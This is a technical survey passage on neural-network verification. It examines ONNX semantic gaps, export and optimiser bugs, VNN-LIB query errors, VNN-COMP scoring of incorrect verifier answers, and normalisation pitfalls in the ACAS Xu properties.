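Cordeiro and colleagues criticised ONNX for summarising convolution in one sentence: the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Version 22 of ONNX's *Conv* page still includes this sentence, then explains the attributes in more detail. The summary does not specify whether to reverse the filter before applying it. Mathematicians reverse it when they define convolution, but deep-learning software does not. With the filter (1, −1), reversal changes the sign of every output that involves two inputs. A machine-checked proof needs an explicit definition of the operator, even though programmers know the convention.

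The ONNX documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of other operators, including MaxPool, and of the broadcasting in Add. ONNX formally defines some operators as small graphs of other operators, but these definitions are only as precise as those of the operators they use.

ONNX provides a program that checks whether a file follows the specification. In its security assurance case, ONNX (2026) describes such validation as "best-effort", so a file that passes may still contain faulty nodes. A file that follows every rule can also contain the wrong weights.

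Precise formulas would settle only part of the meaning. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail:

- **SL0:** mathematical formulas over real numbers or integers.
- **SL1:** the number format, including what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit integer can hold at most 127, for example, so 127 + 1 needs a rule.
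- **SL2:** the order of the elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential.
- **SL3:** the hardware and the compiler, which affect where rounding occurs.

Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA found that ONNX more or less reaches SL0 but lacks critical details for some operators. ONNX falls short of SL1 because it records number formats without defining what happens when a result is out of range.

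The order of operations can affect the result because computers round after each step. In single precision, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) is 0, because −10⁸ + 1 rounds to −10⁸. ONNX leaves the method of execution to implementers, so two correct programs can return different outputs for the same file.

### The original network and its exported version

A verifier reads only the exported network, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as f*. A successful run therefore establishes Ξ(f*), but if a system runs the original network f, its network lemma requires Ξ(f).

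Exporting a network can change what it computes. PyTorch networks are ordinary Python programs, and an exporter may capture them by *tracing*, or running the program on an example input and recording the operations. If the program branches on its input, the trace contains only the branch that the example took. Suppose the car's controller used one formula on the left half of the road and another on the right. A trace made with the car on the left would apply the first formula everywhere. The verifier could then prove the property for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, although the real controller uses a different formula for half of them.

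Jajal and colleagues list several converters that work in the opposite direction, including onnx2torch, but each produces a third network, which someone would then have to compare with f. Engineers lack a proof that a guarantee about f* also holds for f. Such a proof would need a formal meaning for the training framework as well as for ONNX. Some verifiers can prove that two networks give similar outputs on the same inputs, but f would first need the same kind of export.

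A bound on the difference between f and f* would be enough if the property held for f* by a large enough margin. In the car example, the size of δ must be less than 1.25. If a verifier proved a bound of 1.24 for f*, and f and f* never differed by more than 0.01 on the permitted readings, the original bound would hold for f. Valot and colleagues use the same reasoning for measures of average accuracy: they reserve part of the permitted error for differences introduced by deployment. However, they measure those differences on a test set and leave a sound proof of the bound to future research.

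Deploying the ONNX file itself removes f from the chain, and Roy and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the network in a file separate from the query. This does not work for properties that compare several networks, because VNN-LIB 1.0 allows only one network per query. Users merge the ONNX files first, and so verify a file that nobody deploys.

The program that runs the file can also change what the network computes. ONNX Runtime, the usual choice, rewrites the graph to make it faster, and other compilers do the same. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) reports 25 bugs in ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and the compiler TVM. Fifteen caused crashes, and ten produced programs that ran but gave wrong results. All six bugs in ONNX Runtime were in its optimiser. One of the PyTorch bugs replaced the sum of a softmax, a list of probabilities,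 with exactly 1. This is correct for real numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic the sum can come out slightly below 1. The test program rounded the sum down to a whole number, so it could get 0 without the replacement and 1 with it.

### How often conversion changes behaviour

Jajal and colleagues studied torch.onnx and tf2onnx, which convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. They first classified 200 resolved bug reports, 100 for each exporter. In 112 cases the exporter crashed, and in 65 it produced a valid file that computed the wrong function. About three quarters of the failures arose at the stage that replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators. Examples from tf2onnx include an incorrect reshape and an incorrect folding of operations. Bug reports show which faults occur but not how often, since they leave out conversions that worked and errors that nobody noticed.

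To estimate a rate, the researchers exported networks and compared them with the originals. They took 1,761 real models that had both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and also generated 3,544 random networks. They ran the real models on sample inputs that came with them and each random network on 100 random inputs. A conversion counted as a mismatch if any output differed by 10⁻⁷ or more. Many networks failed to convert or to load, which left these comparisons:

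| Networks | Exporter | Ran before and after export | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | tf2onnx | 1,221 | 9 |
| Real | torch.onnx | 1,372 | 11 |
| Random | tf2onnx | 263 | 220 |
| Random | torch.onnx | 981 | 100 |

Among the networks that ran, fewer than 1% of the real models showed a mismatch, compared with about a quarter of the random networks. (Jajal and colleagues give 9% for the random networks because they also count those that never ran.) Not every mismatch is a conversion error, because single-precision numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a difference of one rounding step is enough to cross the threshold. But 312 of the 320 random networks with mismatches contained a sequence of operators that never occurred in a correct conversion. Particular combinations of operators therefore seem to cause mismatches, either through a fault in the exporter or by amplifying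 rounding errors. The networks in the exporters' own test suites contained few of these sequences.

Optimising the file after export can also break it or change the network's outputs. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, an official tool that simplifies the graph, on 130 published models. With its default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 of them. Of the 93 image classifiers, 28 ranked labels differently after optimisation on at least some of the 5,500 test images. The top label never changed, but in the worst case the ten highest-ranked labels differed for 13% of the images.

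Louloudakis and Rajan traced the changed rankings to two faults. The optimiser silently upgraded the format version of older files, and when folding batch normalisation into convolutions, it sometimes wrote out the normalisation formula as several new nodes instead of adjusting the weights. These faults show that a supposedly equivalent rewriting can change a network's outputs without a warning. Most verified properties of classifiers concern only the top label, however, so the results do not establish that any verified answer was wrong.

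Valot and colleagues obtained much closer agreement for two networks that estimate an aircraft's weight and the loads on it. They exported both from Keras to ONNX and produced C code for an embedded processor. On 4,288 and 2,000 test inputs respectively, no output changed by more than 7 × 10⁻⁷, while the tightest accuracy requirements allowed 0.008 and 0.015. But the team always had to change the exported files before the code generators would accept them, and they rebuilt one network by hand because no generator they considered supported its main operator.

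For ordinary networks, export therefore seems to preserve behaviour closely in most cases, and the greater risk seems to come from unusual structures and later optimisation. None of these studies tested the parsers inside verifiers, so the rates they report are weak evidence of how often Marabou or another verifier misreads a correct file.

### Comparing the versions on sample inputs

Jajal and colleagues advise engineers to check that a converted model behaves like the original. For verification, the check should also include substituting the computed values into the verifier's constraints, as described in the previous section. If f in the training framework and f* in ONNX Runtime give different outputs for the same input, the exporter or one of the two programs is at fault. If the outputs agree but the values violate the constraints by more than rounding can explain, the parser or preprocessor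 is the likely cause.

Testing a few inputs can show whether two versions of a single fully connected layer are the same. Two functions of the form xWᵀ + b with m input variables are identical if they agree at zero and at the m vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. In the toy network, the input (1, 0) reveals the transposed matrix, because z₂ should be −1 and comes out as 1. The test needs access to the values inside the network and assumes that both versions of the layer have this form. Rounding also limits its precision.

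A whole ReLU network has no such shortcut, because it can follow a different formula for each combination of active and inactive units. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two versions disagree on 1% of inputs, 100 random samples will miss every disagreement with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Ruling out a disagreement rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 samples without a disagreement, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995.

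Li and colleagues built a tool that draws samples until the evidence is strong enough or it reaches a limit. It accepts if the rate of disagreement is below a chosen threshold, rejects if the rate is above a slightly higher one, and otherwise gives no verdict. The user sets the maximum probability of each kind of wrong verdict. With a threshold of 0.1%, the tool ran 840 checks comparing the labels that original and compiled networks assigned near given inputs. It accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

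Even if the two versions pass the test, they may disagree on one input in a thousand, and f may violate the verified property on one of those inputs. Sampling is therefore good at catching large errors, such as transposed weights or a wrong axis order, but it cannot extend a proof about f* to f.

### The ONNX Safety-Related Profile

The ONNX Safety-Related Profile working group (SONNX) formed in 2024 to define the meaning of a subset of ONNX for safety-critical systems. A profile is a restricted version of a standard with stricter rules. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the group's members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the French research agency CEA and Critical Software itself. Jenn presented the group's method and first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk.

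The group had produced two papers by 2026. The first concerns individual operators and has a public repository, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Each operator there has an informal document that describes it in words, mathematical notation and examples. People use this document to write a formal definition in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. They also write a version that uses the data structures of the C programming language, and prove that it agrees with the formal definition. Why3 then generates C code from that version. The repository covers a small selection of operators, including addition and the sigmoid function, and a formal specification of one simple model, a logistic regression.

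The second paper deals with the graph. According to Critical Software, the high-level definition allows the graph to be executed in more than one way. The team proved that a concrete implementation is deterministic and correct with respect to that definition.

Developers could use the resulting code as a reference for testing faster implementations. A verifier's developers could also prove their parser correct against the definitions, at least for networks that use only the covered operators. The definitions would not show that an exporter had chosen the right operator or copied the right weights.

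Cordeiro and colleagues called the group's work "embryonic" in 2025. In 2026, Roy and colleagues noted that the group had still not announced a release date for the profile.

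## VNN-LIB 1.0 and the verification competition: a query format without a semantics

Even if an ONNX file had an exact meaning, a verifier would still need a VNN-LIB query, which describes the inputs and outputs that count as a counterexample. Version 1.0 leaves much of the query's meaning to convention, so it is easy to encode a property wrongly without noticing.

### What the format leaves to convention

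The verification competition, VNN-COMP, adopted VNN-LIB for its second edition in 2021. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) later described the principles behind VNN-LIB and a toolset for displaying networks and converting them between formats. VNN-LIB uses a small part of the notation of SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose logic solvers. A query compares real-valued quantities and combines the comparisons with "and" and "or".

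An SMT-LIB file defines its whole problem, whereas a VNN-LIB file refers to a separate network, and only the X and Y variable names connect the two. An input often has several dimensions, but version 1.0 has variables only for single numbers, so the writer has to flatten the input into a list. If the input has two rows and three columns, numbered from zero, X4 is the middle number of the second row when counting along the rows, but the last number of the first row when counting down the columns. The usual convention is to count along the rows, but the file doesn't indicate whether its writer did so. Two of the competing verifiers, CORA and NNV, run in MATLAB, which stores arrays column by column, so their developers have to convert between the two orders.

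Version 1.0 also assumes one network with one input and one output. People get around these limits by merging networks, as described earlier, or by moving part of the property into the network. In one competition benchmark, a bound on the output depends on the input, so its developers added a connection that copies the input values to the output. In another, about electrical power grids, the network calculates how far its predictions violate the physical constraints, because VNN-LIB has no sines or cosines.

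The writer of a query also cannot specify a number type. Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, while many verifiers reason about real numbers. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which violates the bound X0 ≤ 0.1 if the bound is a real number but satisfies it if the bound is also rounded to 32 bits. The two readings give opposite answers when the property fails only at that input.

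Finally, the writer has to negate the property by hand, and may forget to do so or negate it incorrectly. Suppose a network that recognises handwritten digits should give the digit 3 the highest score. The property fails if at least one of the other nine digits scores as high as 3, so the query needs nine comparisons combined with "or". If the writer puts them in nine separate assertions, the verifier combines them with "and" and looks for an input on which all nine digits score at least as high as 3. A network that always ranks 8 first and 3 second violates the property on every input, but this query has no solution.

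### Incompatible parsers

Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so nothing settles which texts are valid. According to Roy and colleagues, solvers have implemented "mutually incompatible variants" of the language. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that each team had to write its own parser and that the tools accept slightly different syntax, but neither work lists the differences.

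Published descriptions of the format disagree about whether it allows arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, and their grammar for version 2.0 includes addition and multiplication. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the format only as a subset of the part of SMT-LIB that covers linear arithmetic. A developer who followed one description could reject a file that another developer's parser accepts.

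There is also one documented gap in a parser. Agate, a new verifier that entered the competition in 2026, used its own VNN-LIB parser, which could not read strict inequalities such as "less than". A parser that stops with an error on an unfamiliar construct does little harm, but one that substitutes a similar construct may change the answer. The running example from the earlier sections, with inputs between 0 and 1, shows how:

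y = −ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If x₂ is at least x₁, this simplifies to x₂ − 4x₁. Otherwise y is −2x₁ − x₂, which is never positive. The largest output is therefore 1, reached only at (0, 1). The property "y is less than 1" fails only at that point, so the point is the only solution to the correct query, y ≥ 1. A parser that reads "≥" as ">" removes this solution, and the verifier returns "unsatisfiable". Reading ">" as "≥" is sound, as in the earlier Marabou example.

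### Three wrong queries about one network

Each of the following errors produces a well-formed file, and a correct verifier answers "unsatisfiable".

The first is a missing negation. Suppose an engineer requires y ≥ 2 for all inputs between 0 and 1. The network violates this everywhere, because its output never exceeds 1. The query should look for outputs of 2 or less, but the engineer copies the requirement unchanged:

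```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 2.0))
```

No input satisfies all three lines, so the tool reports the property as verified. A certificate would be easy to produce, since y ≤ 0 if the second ReLU is inactive and y ≤ x₂ − 4x₁ ≤ 1 if it is active.

This error gives a badly wrong result, but it is the easiest to catch. A query without the negation is unsatisfiable only if no input in the range meets the requirement, so running the original network on any input in the range exposes the mistake. At (0, 0), for example, the output is 0, but the requirement is at least 2.

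The second error swaps the inputs. The engineer now wants y ≤ 0 whenever x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 1. This is false at (0, 1), where y = 1. But the engineer believes that the network receives x₂ first, and writes:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.5 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 0.0))
```

The verifier now considers only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5. The largest output on these inputs is −1, at (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the query has no solution and the false property appears to hold.

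Testing the network against the original property can reveal the swap, but a single test may miss it. The property fails where x₂ is greater than 4x₁, which is 3/16 of the intended range, so twenty random tests have about a 1.6% chance of all missing that region. A better check, which doesn't require running the network, is for the engineer to take an input that the property should cover, put it in the order in which the deployed program passes it to the network, and substitute it into the first two lines of the query. The input (0.1, 0.9) fails because 0.1 is below 0.5. Half of the intended inputs would fail in the same way, so ten random ones have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing the swap.

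The third error is a pair of contradictory bounds. A slip of the keyboard could produce

```
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X0) (<= X0 0.4)))
```

No number is at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, so the query has no solution, whatever the network computes or the output line requires. Every property "holds" for an empty set of inputs. To detect this, the engineer can delete the output line and run the verifier again. Any permitted input solves the remaining query, so if the verifier still returns "unsatisfiable", the bounds permit no input. For simple ranges like these, a script can compare each lower bound with its upper bound instead.

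| Error | Run the network on one intended input and check the property | Substitute one intended input into the query's bounds | Delete the output line and run the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing negation | Always reveals it | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |
| Swapped inputs | 3 chances in 16 | 1 chance in 2 | Does not reveal it |
| Contradictory bounds | Only if the property fails at that input | Always reveals it | Always reveals it |

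The odds in the second row apply to a random input in this example. A second verifier or a proof checker would miss all three errors, because in each case "unsatisfiable" is the right answer to the query in the file.

### How the competition settles conflicting answers

The VNN-COMP organisers use only the input when they replay a counterexample. Tools are also supposed to record the resulting output, but some left it out or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's.

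In both 2025 and 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored nothing. The penalty applies to a wrong "unsatisfiable" only when another tool finds a counterexample. If a tool cannot settle a query and guesses "unsatisfiable", the guess gains points on average when the chance that another tool refutes it is below 10 in 160, or 6.25%. On a hard query the chance may well be lower, even if the guess is probably wrong. A tool's score on a benchmark also cannot fall below zero, so once a tool has lost all its points there, further wrong answers do not lower its score.

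Rounding makes it harder to decide what counts as a refutation. When scoring the 2025 results without a tolerance, Kaulen and colleagues credited NNV with proving 190 of 200 properties of image classifiers and α,β-CROWN with refuting 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 properties counted as both proved and refuted. With a tolerance of one millionth, NNV received 19 penalties on that benchmark.

Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the question, because a query with no solution may gain one when its constraints become slightly looser. For 2026 the organisers fixed the versions of the replay software and divided counterexamples into three groups. If the input and the replayed output satisfy the query exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any answer of "unsatisfiable". If the input is exact but the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample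 earns full points but does not refute those answers. Any other counterexample counts as incorrect.

Contradictory answers can both earn points under this rule. In the running example, the property "y is less than 1.00005" is true, because y never exceeds 1. A tool that proves it earns 10 points. A tool that offers (0, 1) as a counterexample misses the required output by only 0.00005, so it also earns 10. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid penalizing tools for rounding, but the published totals of correct answers can therefore include false ones.

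### Incorrect answers in 2025 and 2026

Of the 62 incorrect or unsupported results in the strict scoring for 2025, SobolBox produced 55, NeuralSAT five and CORA two. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and estimates their range from the extremes it finds. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited the tool with 1,122 such answers that year. NNV's developers also describe a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A credited "unsatisfiable" is therefore not always a proof, even according to the tool's developers.

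The 2026 competition recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track, compared with about 24,400 credited answers:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer, David Shriver, found a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The scores support this explanation. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, and on several benchmarks its penalties equal or nearly equal the number of properties that other tools refuted. It had 661 penalties against 662 refuted properties on a sentence-classification benchmark, and 12 against 12 on another. Agate seems to have found real violations and then reported the wrong inputs. This translation error affected the verifier's output rather than its input,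 so replaying the counterexamples can detect it.

Most of the penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum, 86 and 54 respectively, came from the sentence benchmark, where neither tool had any in 2025. The new rule that inputs must satisfy the query exactly may have caused them. Both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so a new bug in that tool is a less likely cause. But the organisers give no explanation, and their totals do not separate bad counterexamples from false claims of "unsatisfiable".

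Neither report attributes an incorrect answer to a misread query or a faulty benchmark file, but such errors could still be common because the scoring would rarely expose them. For example, if a benchmark file contains contradictory bounds, every correct tool answers "unsatisfiable" and receives 10 points.

Even an error inside a single tool can escape notice. In 2026, ACT answered "unsatisfiable" to all 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of image network. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, gave that answer to 123. No tool found a counterexample, as expected, because the benchmark's developers had removed most properties that an automated attack could refute. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be right, and they earned it the top score on that benchmark, but the competition could not check the 77 or more that α,β-CROWN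 could not confirm.

### Benchmarks with known or planted answers

Developers can avoid this difficulty by building problems whose answers they know in advance. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark converts logical formulas, 50 that can be made true and 50 that cannot, into small ReLU networks. Each input stands for a variable of the formula, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network's first output gives the formula's value, and its second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query requires the first output to be at least 1 and the second to be at most 0, so it has a solution exactly when the formula does.

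A ReLU can test whether a clause of a formula is false. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. If the network starts from 1 and subtracts one such term for each clause, the first output is 1 only when all the clauses are true.

The correct answer comes from the formula, so it does not depend on any verifier, VNN-LIB parser or ONNX parser. A wrong answer shows that something failed between the formula and the verifier's output. In 2025, SobolBox had 33 incorrect results on these 100 problems. In 2026, Agate had 42, SuperSimple had 14 and CORA had one.

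The α,β-CROWN team developed SoundnessBench for the competition, inspired by *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues. Its properties have deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. One such attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a permitted input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. Many verifiers run an attack of this kind first and try to prove the property only if it fails. If the attack misses the planted counterexample, the verifier tries to prove a false property, and any proof it reports must contain an error.

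In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 properties in the benchmark. CORA claimed to have verified 18 of them and NeuralSAT 12. Under the strict scoring, both tools earned points for these answers. With the small tolerance, the number of incorrect results across the regular track rose by 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT. A property with a planted counterexample should be false, so these were probably real errors.

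The 2026 version had 60 properties. Five tools each received credit for verifying 14 of them, which suggests that the developers had added some true properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 45 properties and had one incorrect result on its own team's benchmark, while NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results.

The organisers do not yet score tools against the known answers. In both 2025 and 2026 they listed this as an idea for later competitions.

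Known-answer tests also miss some errors. They can expose a bad parser only if the benchmark uses the construct that the parser misreads. SoundnessBench uses only common network operations, so it would not test how a tool reads an unusual one. A tool that passes every known-answer test will still give the wrong result if an engineer swaps two inputs in a new query.

### Why agreement among tools is weak evidence

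Suppose five verifiers each have a 1% chance of wrongly answering "unsatisfiable" to the same query. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in ten billion. But if the benchmark file also has a 1% chance of containing a mistake like the swapped inputs, the chance that all five give a misleading answer is about 1%, and adding more verifiers would not reduce it.

Sharing a parser can similarly give several tools the same error. The VNN-COMP 2025 website directs participants to a Python package for reading VNN-LIB files and to CoCoNet. If several teams use the same package and it confuses "≥" with ">", their tools will all check the same wrong query. Separate parsers make this less likely, but they also led to the incompatible variants. Version 2.0 of the format comes with standard parsers and a formal grammar, which should reduce disagreements about syntax,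 but a bug in one of those parsers could spread to many tools.

Verifiers also share other code and ideas. SuperSimple calculates its bounds with a library written by the α,β-CROWN team, and the new verifier n2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same university. ACT checks its calculated bounds against sample runs of the network, which can expose errors in the calculation. But if ACT parses the ONNX file incorrectly, the sample runs and the bounds may both come from the wrong network.

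In 2026, every benchmark in the regular track included its queries in both versions of VNN-LIB. Tools that could not read part of a version 2.0 file used version 1.0 instead. Two tools could therefore answer the same problem from different files. If one program generated the two files, a mistake in it would appear in both. Agreement between the tools would be stronger evidence if two people had written the queries separately from the same requirement and the verifiers used different parsers.

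## The ACAS Xu aircraft properties: physical units and normalised inputs

In the running example, the query used the same numbers the user cared about. In a real system, the two usually differ. For example, a network that advises an aircraft may receive −0.3 when the other aircraft is 1,500 feet away. The ACAS Xu networks, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the oldest benchmark in neural network verification, show how people convert between the two and what happens when they make a mistake.

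### The networks and property 3

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one aircraft, the *ownship*, how to turn to avoid another, the *intruder*. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verification algorithm on these networks.

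Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the two speeds. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is the network's advice.

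Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Their formal version covers encounters in which:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians;
- the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians;
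- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The formal property is much narrower than its description in words. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. Headings run from −π to π, and an intruder flying straight at the ownship has a heading of π, or equivalently −π. The property covers a heading of 3.12 but not its mirror image, −3.12. It therefore includes only half of the nearly head-on encounters in the description, and no later step can restore the other half.

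Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks and proved it for all of them.

### Converting feet into the network's units

Networks train better on inputs of similar size, so the developers subtracted a mean from each measurement and divided the result by a range. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from the company that makes MATLAB, lists the constants. For the distance ρ in feet, the scaled input is

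x = (ρ − 19791.091) / 60261.

The two ends of property 3's distance range become

(1500 − 19791.091) / 60261 = −18291.091 / 60261 ≈ −0.303531

(1800 − 19791.091) / 60261 = −17991.091 / 60261 ≈ −0.298553.

Published encodings give more digits. The table shows the bounds in *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR platform. CAISAR's developers adapted them from the property files distributed with Marabou, so the values differ from the specification, according to a note in the documentation on the code server of Frama-C, a related software-analysis project.

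| Input | Property 3 | Mean | Range | Published scaled bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 19791.091 | 60261 | −0.3035311561 to −0.2985528119 |
| Angle to intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | 2π | −0.0095492966 to 0.0095492966 |
| Intruder's heading (radians) | 3.10 to π | 0 | 2π | 0.4933803236 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 650 | 1100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
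| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 600 | 1200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The published figures agree with the calculation to ten decimal places. The last two rows have identical scaled bounds although their physical ranges differ, so a reader of the query cannot tell which speed is which.

Someone seems to have chosen the bounds in Property 1 as round numbers for the network's normalised inputs, then converted them into physical units. The property concerns intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away, which is an odd distance to choose but scales to exactly 0.6. Its speed limits of 1,145 and 60 feet per second scale to 0.45 and −0.45.

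### Rounding at the edges of the region

With more digits, the lower end of the distance range is −0.30353115614, slightly below the published bound of −0.3035311561. The query therefore leaves out distances from 1,500 feet to about 1,500.000002 feet. At the upper end, rounding adds about two millionths of a foot. Rounding is sound only if it leaves out no inputs, so a careful encoder rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Here the lower bound should be −0.3035311562.

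The gap is less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide, but 32-bit arithmetic widens it. Near −0.3, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which corresponds to 0.0018 feet. Rounding the scaled value of 1,500 feet to the nearest 32-bit number gives about −0.30353117, which is outside the published bound unless the verifier rounds the bound in the same way. The deployed network can therefore receive an input that the proof does not cover.

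The scores would have to change very steeply for the advice to be wrong only in so thin a strip. An engineer can avoid the question by verifying a slightly larger region, for example from 1,499 to 1,801 feet, but the verifier may then find a counterexample just outside the intended range.

### The lowest score is the advice

Number the outputs from Y0, the score for "clear of conflict", to Y4. Property 3 holds at an input if at least one other score is lower than Y0. Its negation is that none is lower:

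```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

These lines need no scaling constants. Each of the five original scores is about 373.95 times the corresponding network output plus 7.52, so the conversion does not change their order. Property 1 does need the constants, because it limits the original "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, which is about 3.99 in network space. An engineer who left the limit at 1,500 would permit original scores of up to about 561,000, and the verifier would probably prove this much weaker statement easily.

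The program in CAISAR's tutorial and the tutorial's explanation treat ties differently. The program, like the four lines above, counts "clear of conflict" as minimal even if another score equals it. The explanation only requires Y0 to be greater than *or equal to* another score. The program's version is stricter and therefore safer. Under the explanation's version, a network could give "clear of conflict" and "weak left" the same lowest score and still satisfy the property, although software that picks the first of the tied advisories would advise "clear of conflict".

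Most classifiers choose the highest score. A reader who assumed the same of ACAS Xu would search for inputs at which "clear of conflict" scores highest:

```
(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
(assert (>= Y0 Y2))
(assert (>= Y0 Y3))
(assert (>= Y0 Y4))
```

If this query is unsatisfiable, "clear of conflict" is never the network's last choice in a head-on encounter. That is the output condition of property 2, which Katz and colleagues intended for distant, slow intruders. A network that returns the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 0.0) correctly advises strong left, but the mistaken query treats these scores as a violation. If another network always gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, the query has no solution and the verifier reports success, even though that network advises the aircraft to carry on towards every intruder in the region.

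MathWorks reverses the scores by multiplying the last layer by −1, so that standard MATLAB functions, which pick the highest score, return the right advisory. In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, property 3 therefore requires that "clear of conflict" not have the maximum score, and property 1 requires a score of at least −1,500 instead of at most 1,500. Both are correct for the modified networks but would express different properties in a query about the original files. MathWorks explains in another example that an option for the verifier α,β-CROWN also has to change from "max" to "min".

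### The embedding gap in numbers

We can now write out the linking lemma from the first section for property 3. The embedding function e applies the five conversions in the table, and the unembedding function u picks the advisory with the lowest score. Φ is the property in feet and radians, and Ξ is the same requirement on the box of scaled inputs. Ξ implies Φ if e sends every encounter that Φ covers into that box. Each conversion is a straight line with a positive slope, so checking the two ends of each range is enough.

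The lemma is false with the published decimals, because the conversion sends 1,500 feet to a point just outside the box, and the heading of 3.10 radians falls outside by a similar amount. Rounding the box's two corresponding bounds down would repair the lemma.

Anyone who does this check needs the scaling constants, which neither the query nor the certificate contains. Marabou's certificate would list scaled bounds and network weights, which have no units. If the aircraft's software used a mean of 20,000 instead of 19,791.091, the same certificate would apply to distances from about 1,709 to 2,009 feet. The proof checker would still accept the certificate, but the proof would no longer cover encounters between 1,500 and 1,709 feet.

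Developers have kept the constants in several places:

- **In the user's own code.** The competition's ONNX files expect scaled inputs, so users must scale the measurements themselves.
- **In the network file.** MathWorks uses another version of the networks, which accepts feet and radians directly. A developer can produce such a file by changing the first layer, since w(ρ − 19791.091)/60261 is the same as (w/60261)ρ plus a constant.
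- **Beside the weights in an NNet file.** This text format can hold information about the inputs as well as the layers. pycasx, a Python library for collision avoidance networks, reads the minimum value of each input from it.
- **In the specification.** A later version of CAISAR's example defines functions that convert in both directions and states the properties in physical units.
- **In a generated network.** In test output that accompanies Bobot (2024), in *Can convert to ONNX output terms*, a change to CAISAR's code, the VNN-LIB bounds are in feet and radians because CAISAR writes a new network file that includes the input scaling. The limit on the output is still the scaled 3.99, so one query mixes the two kinds of unit.

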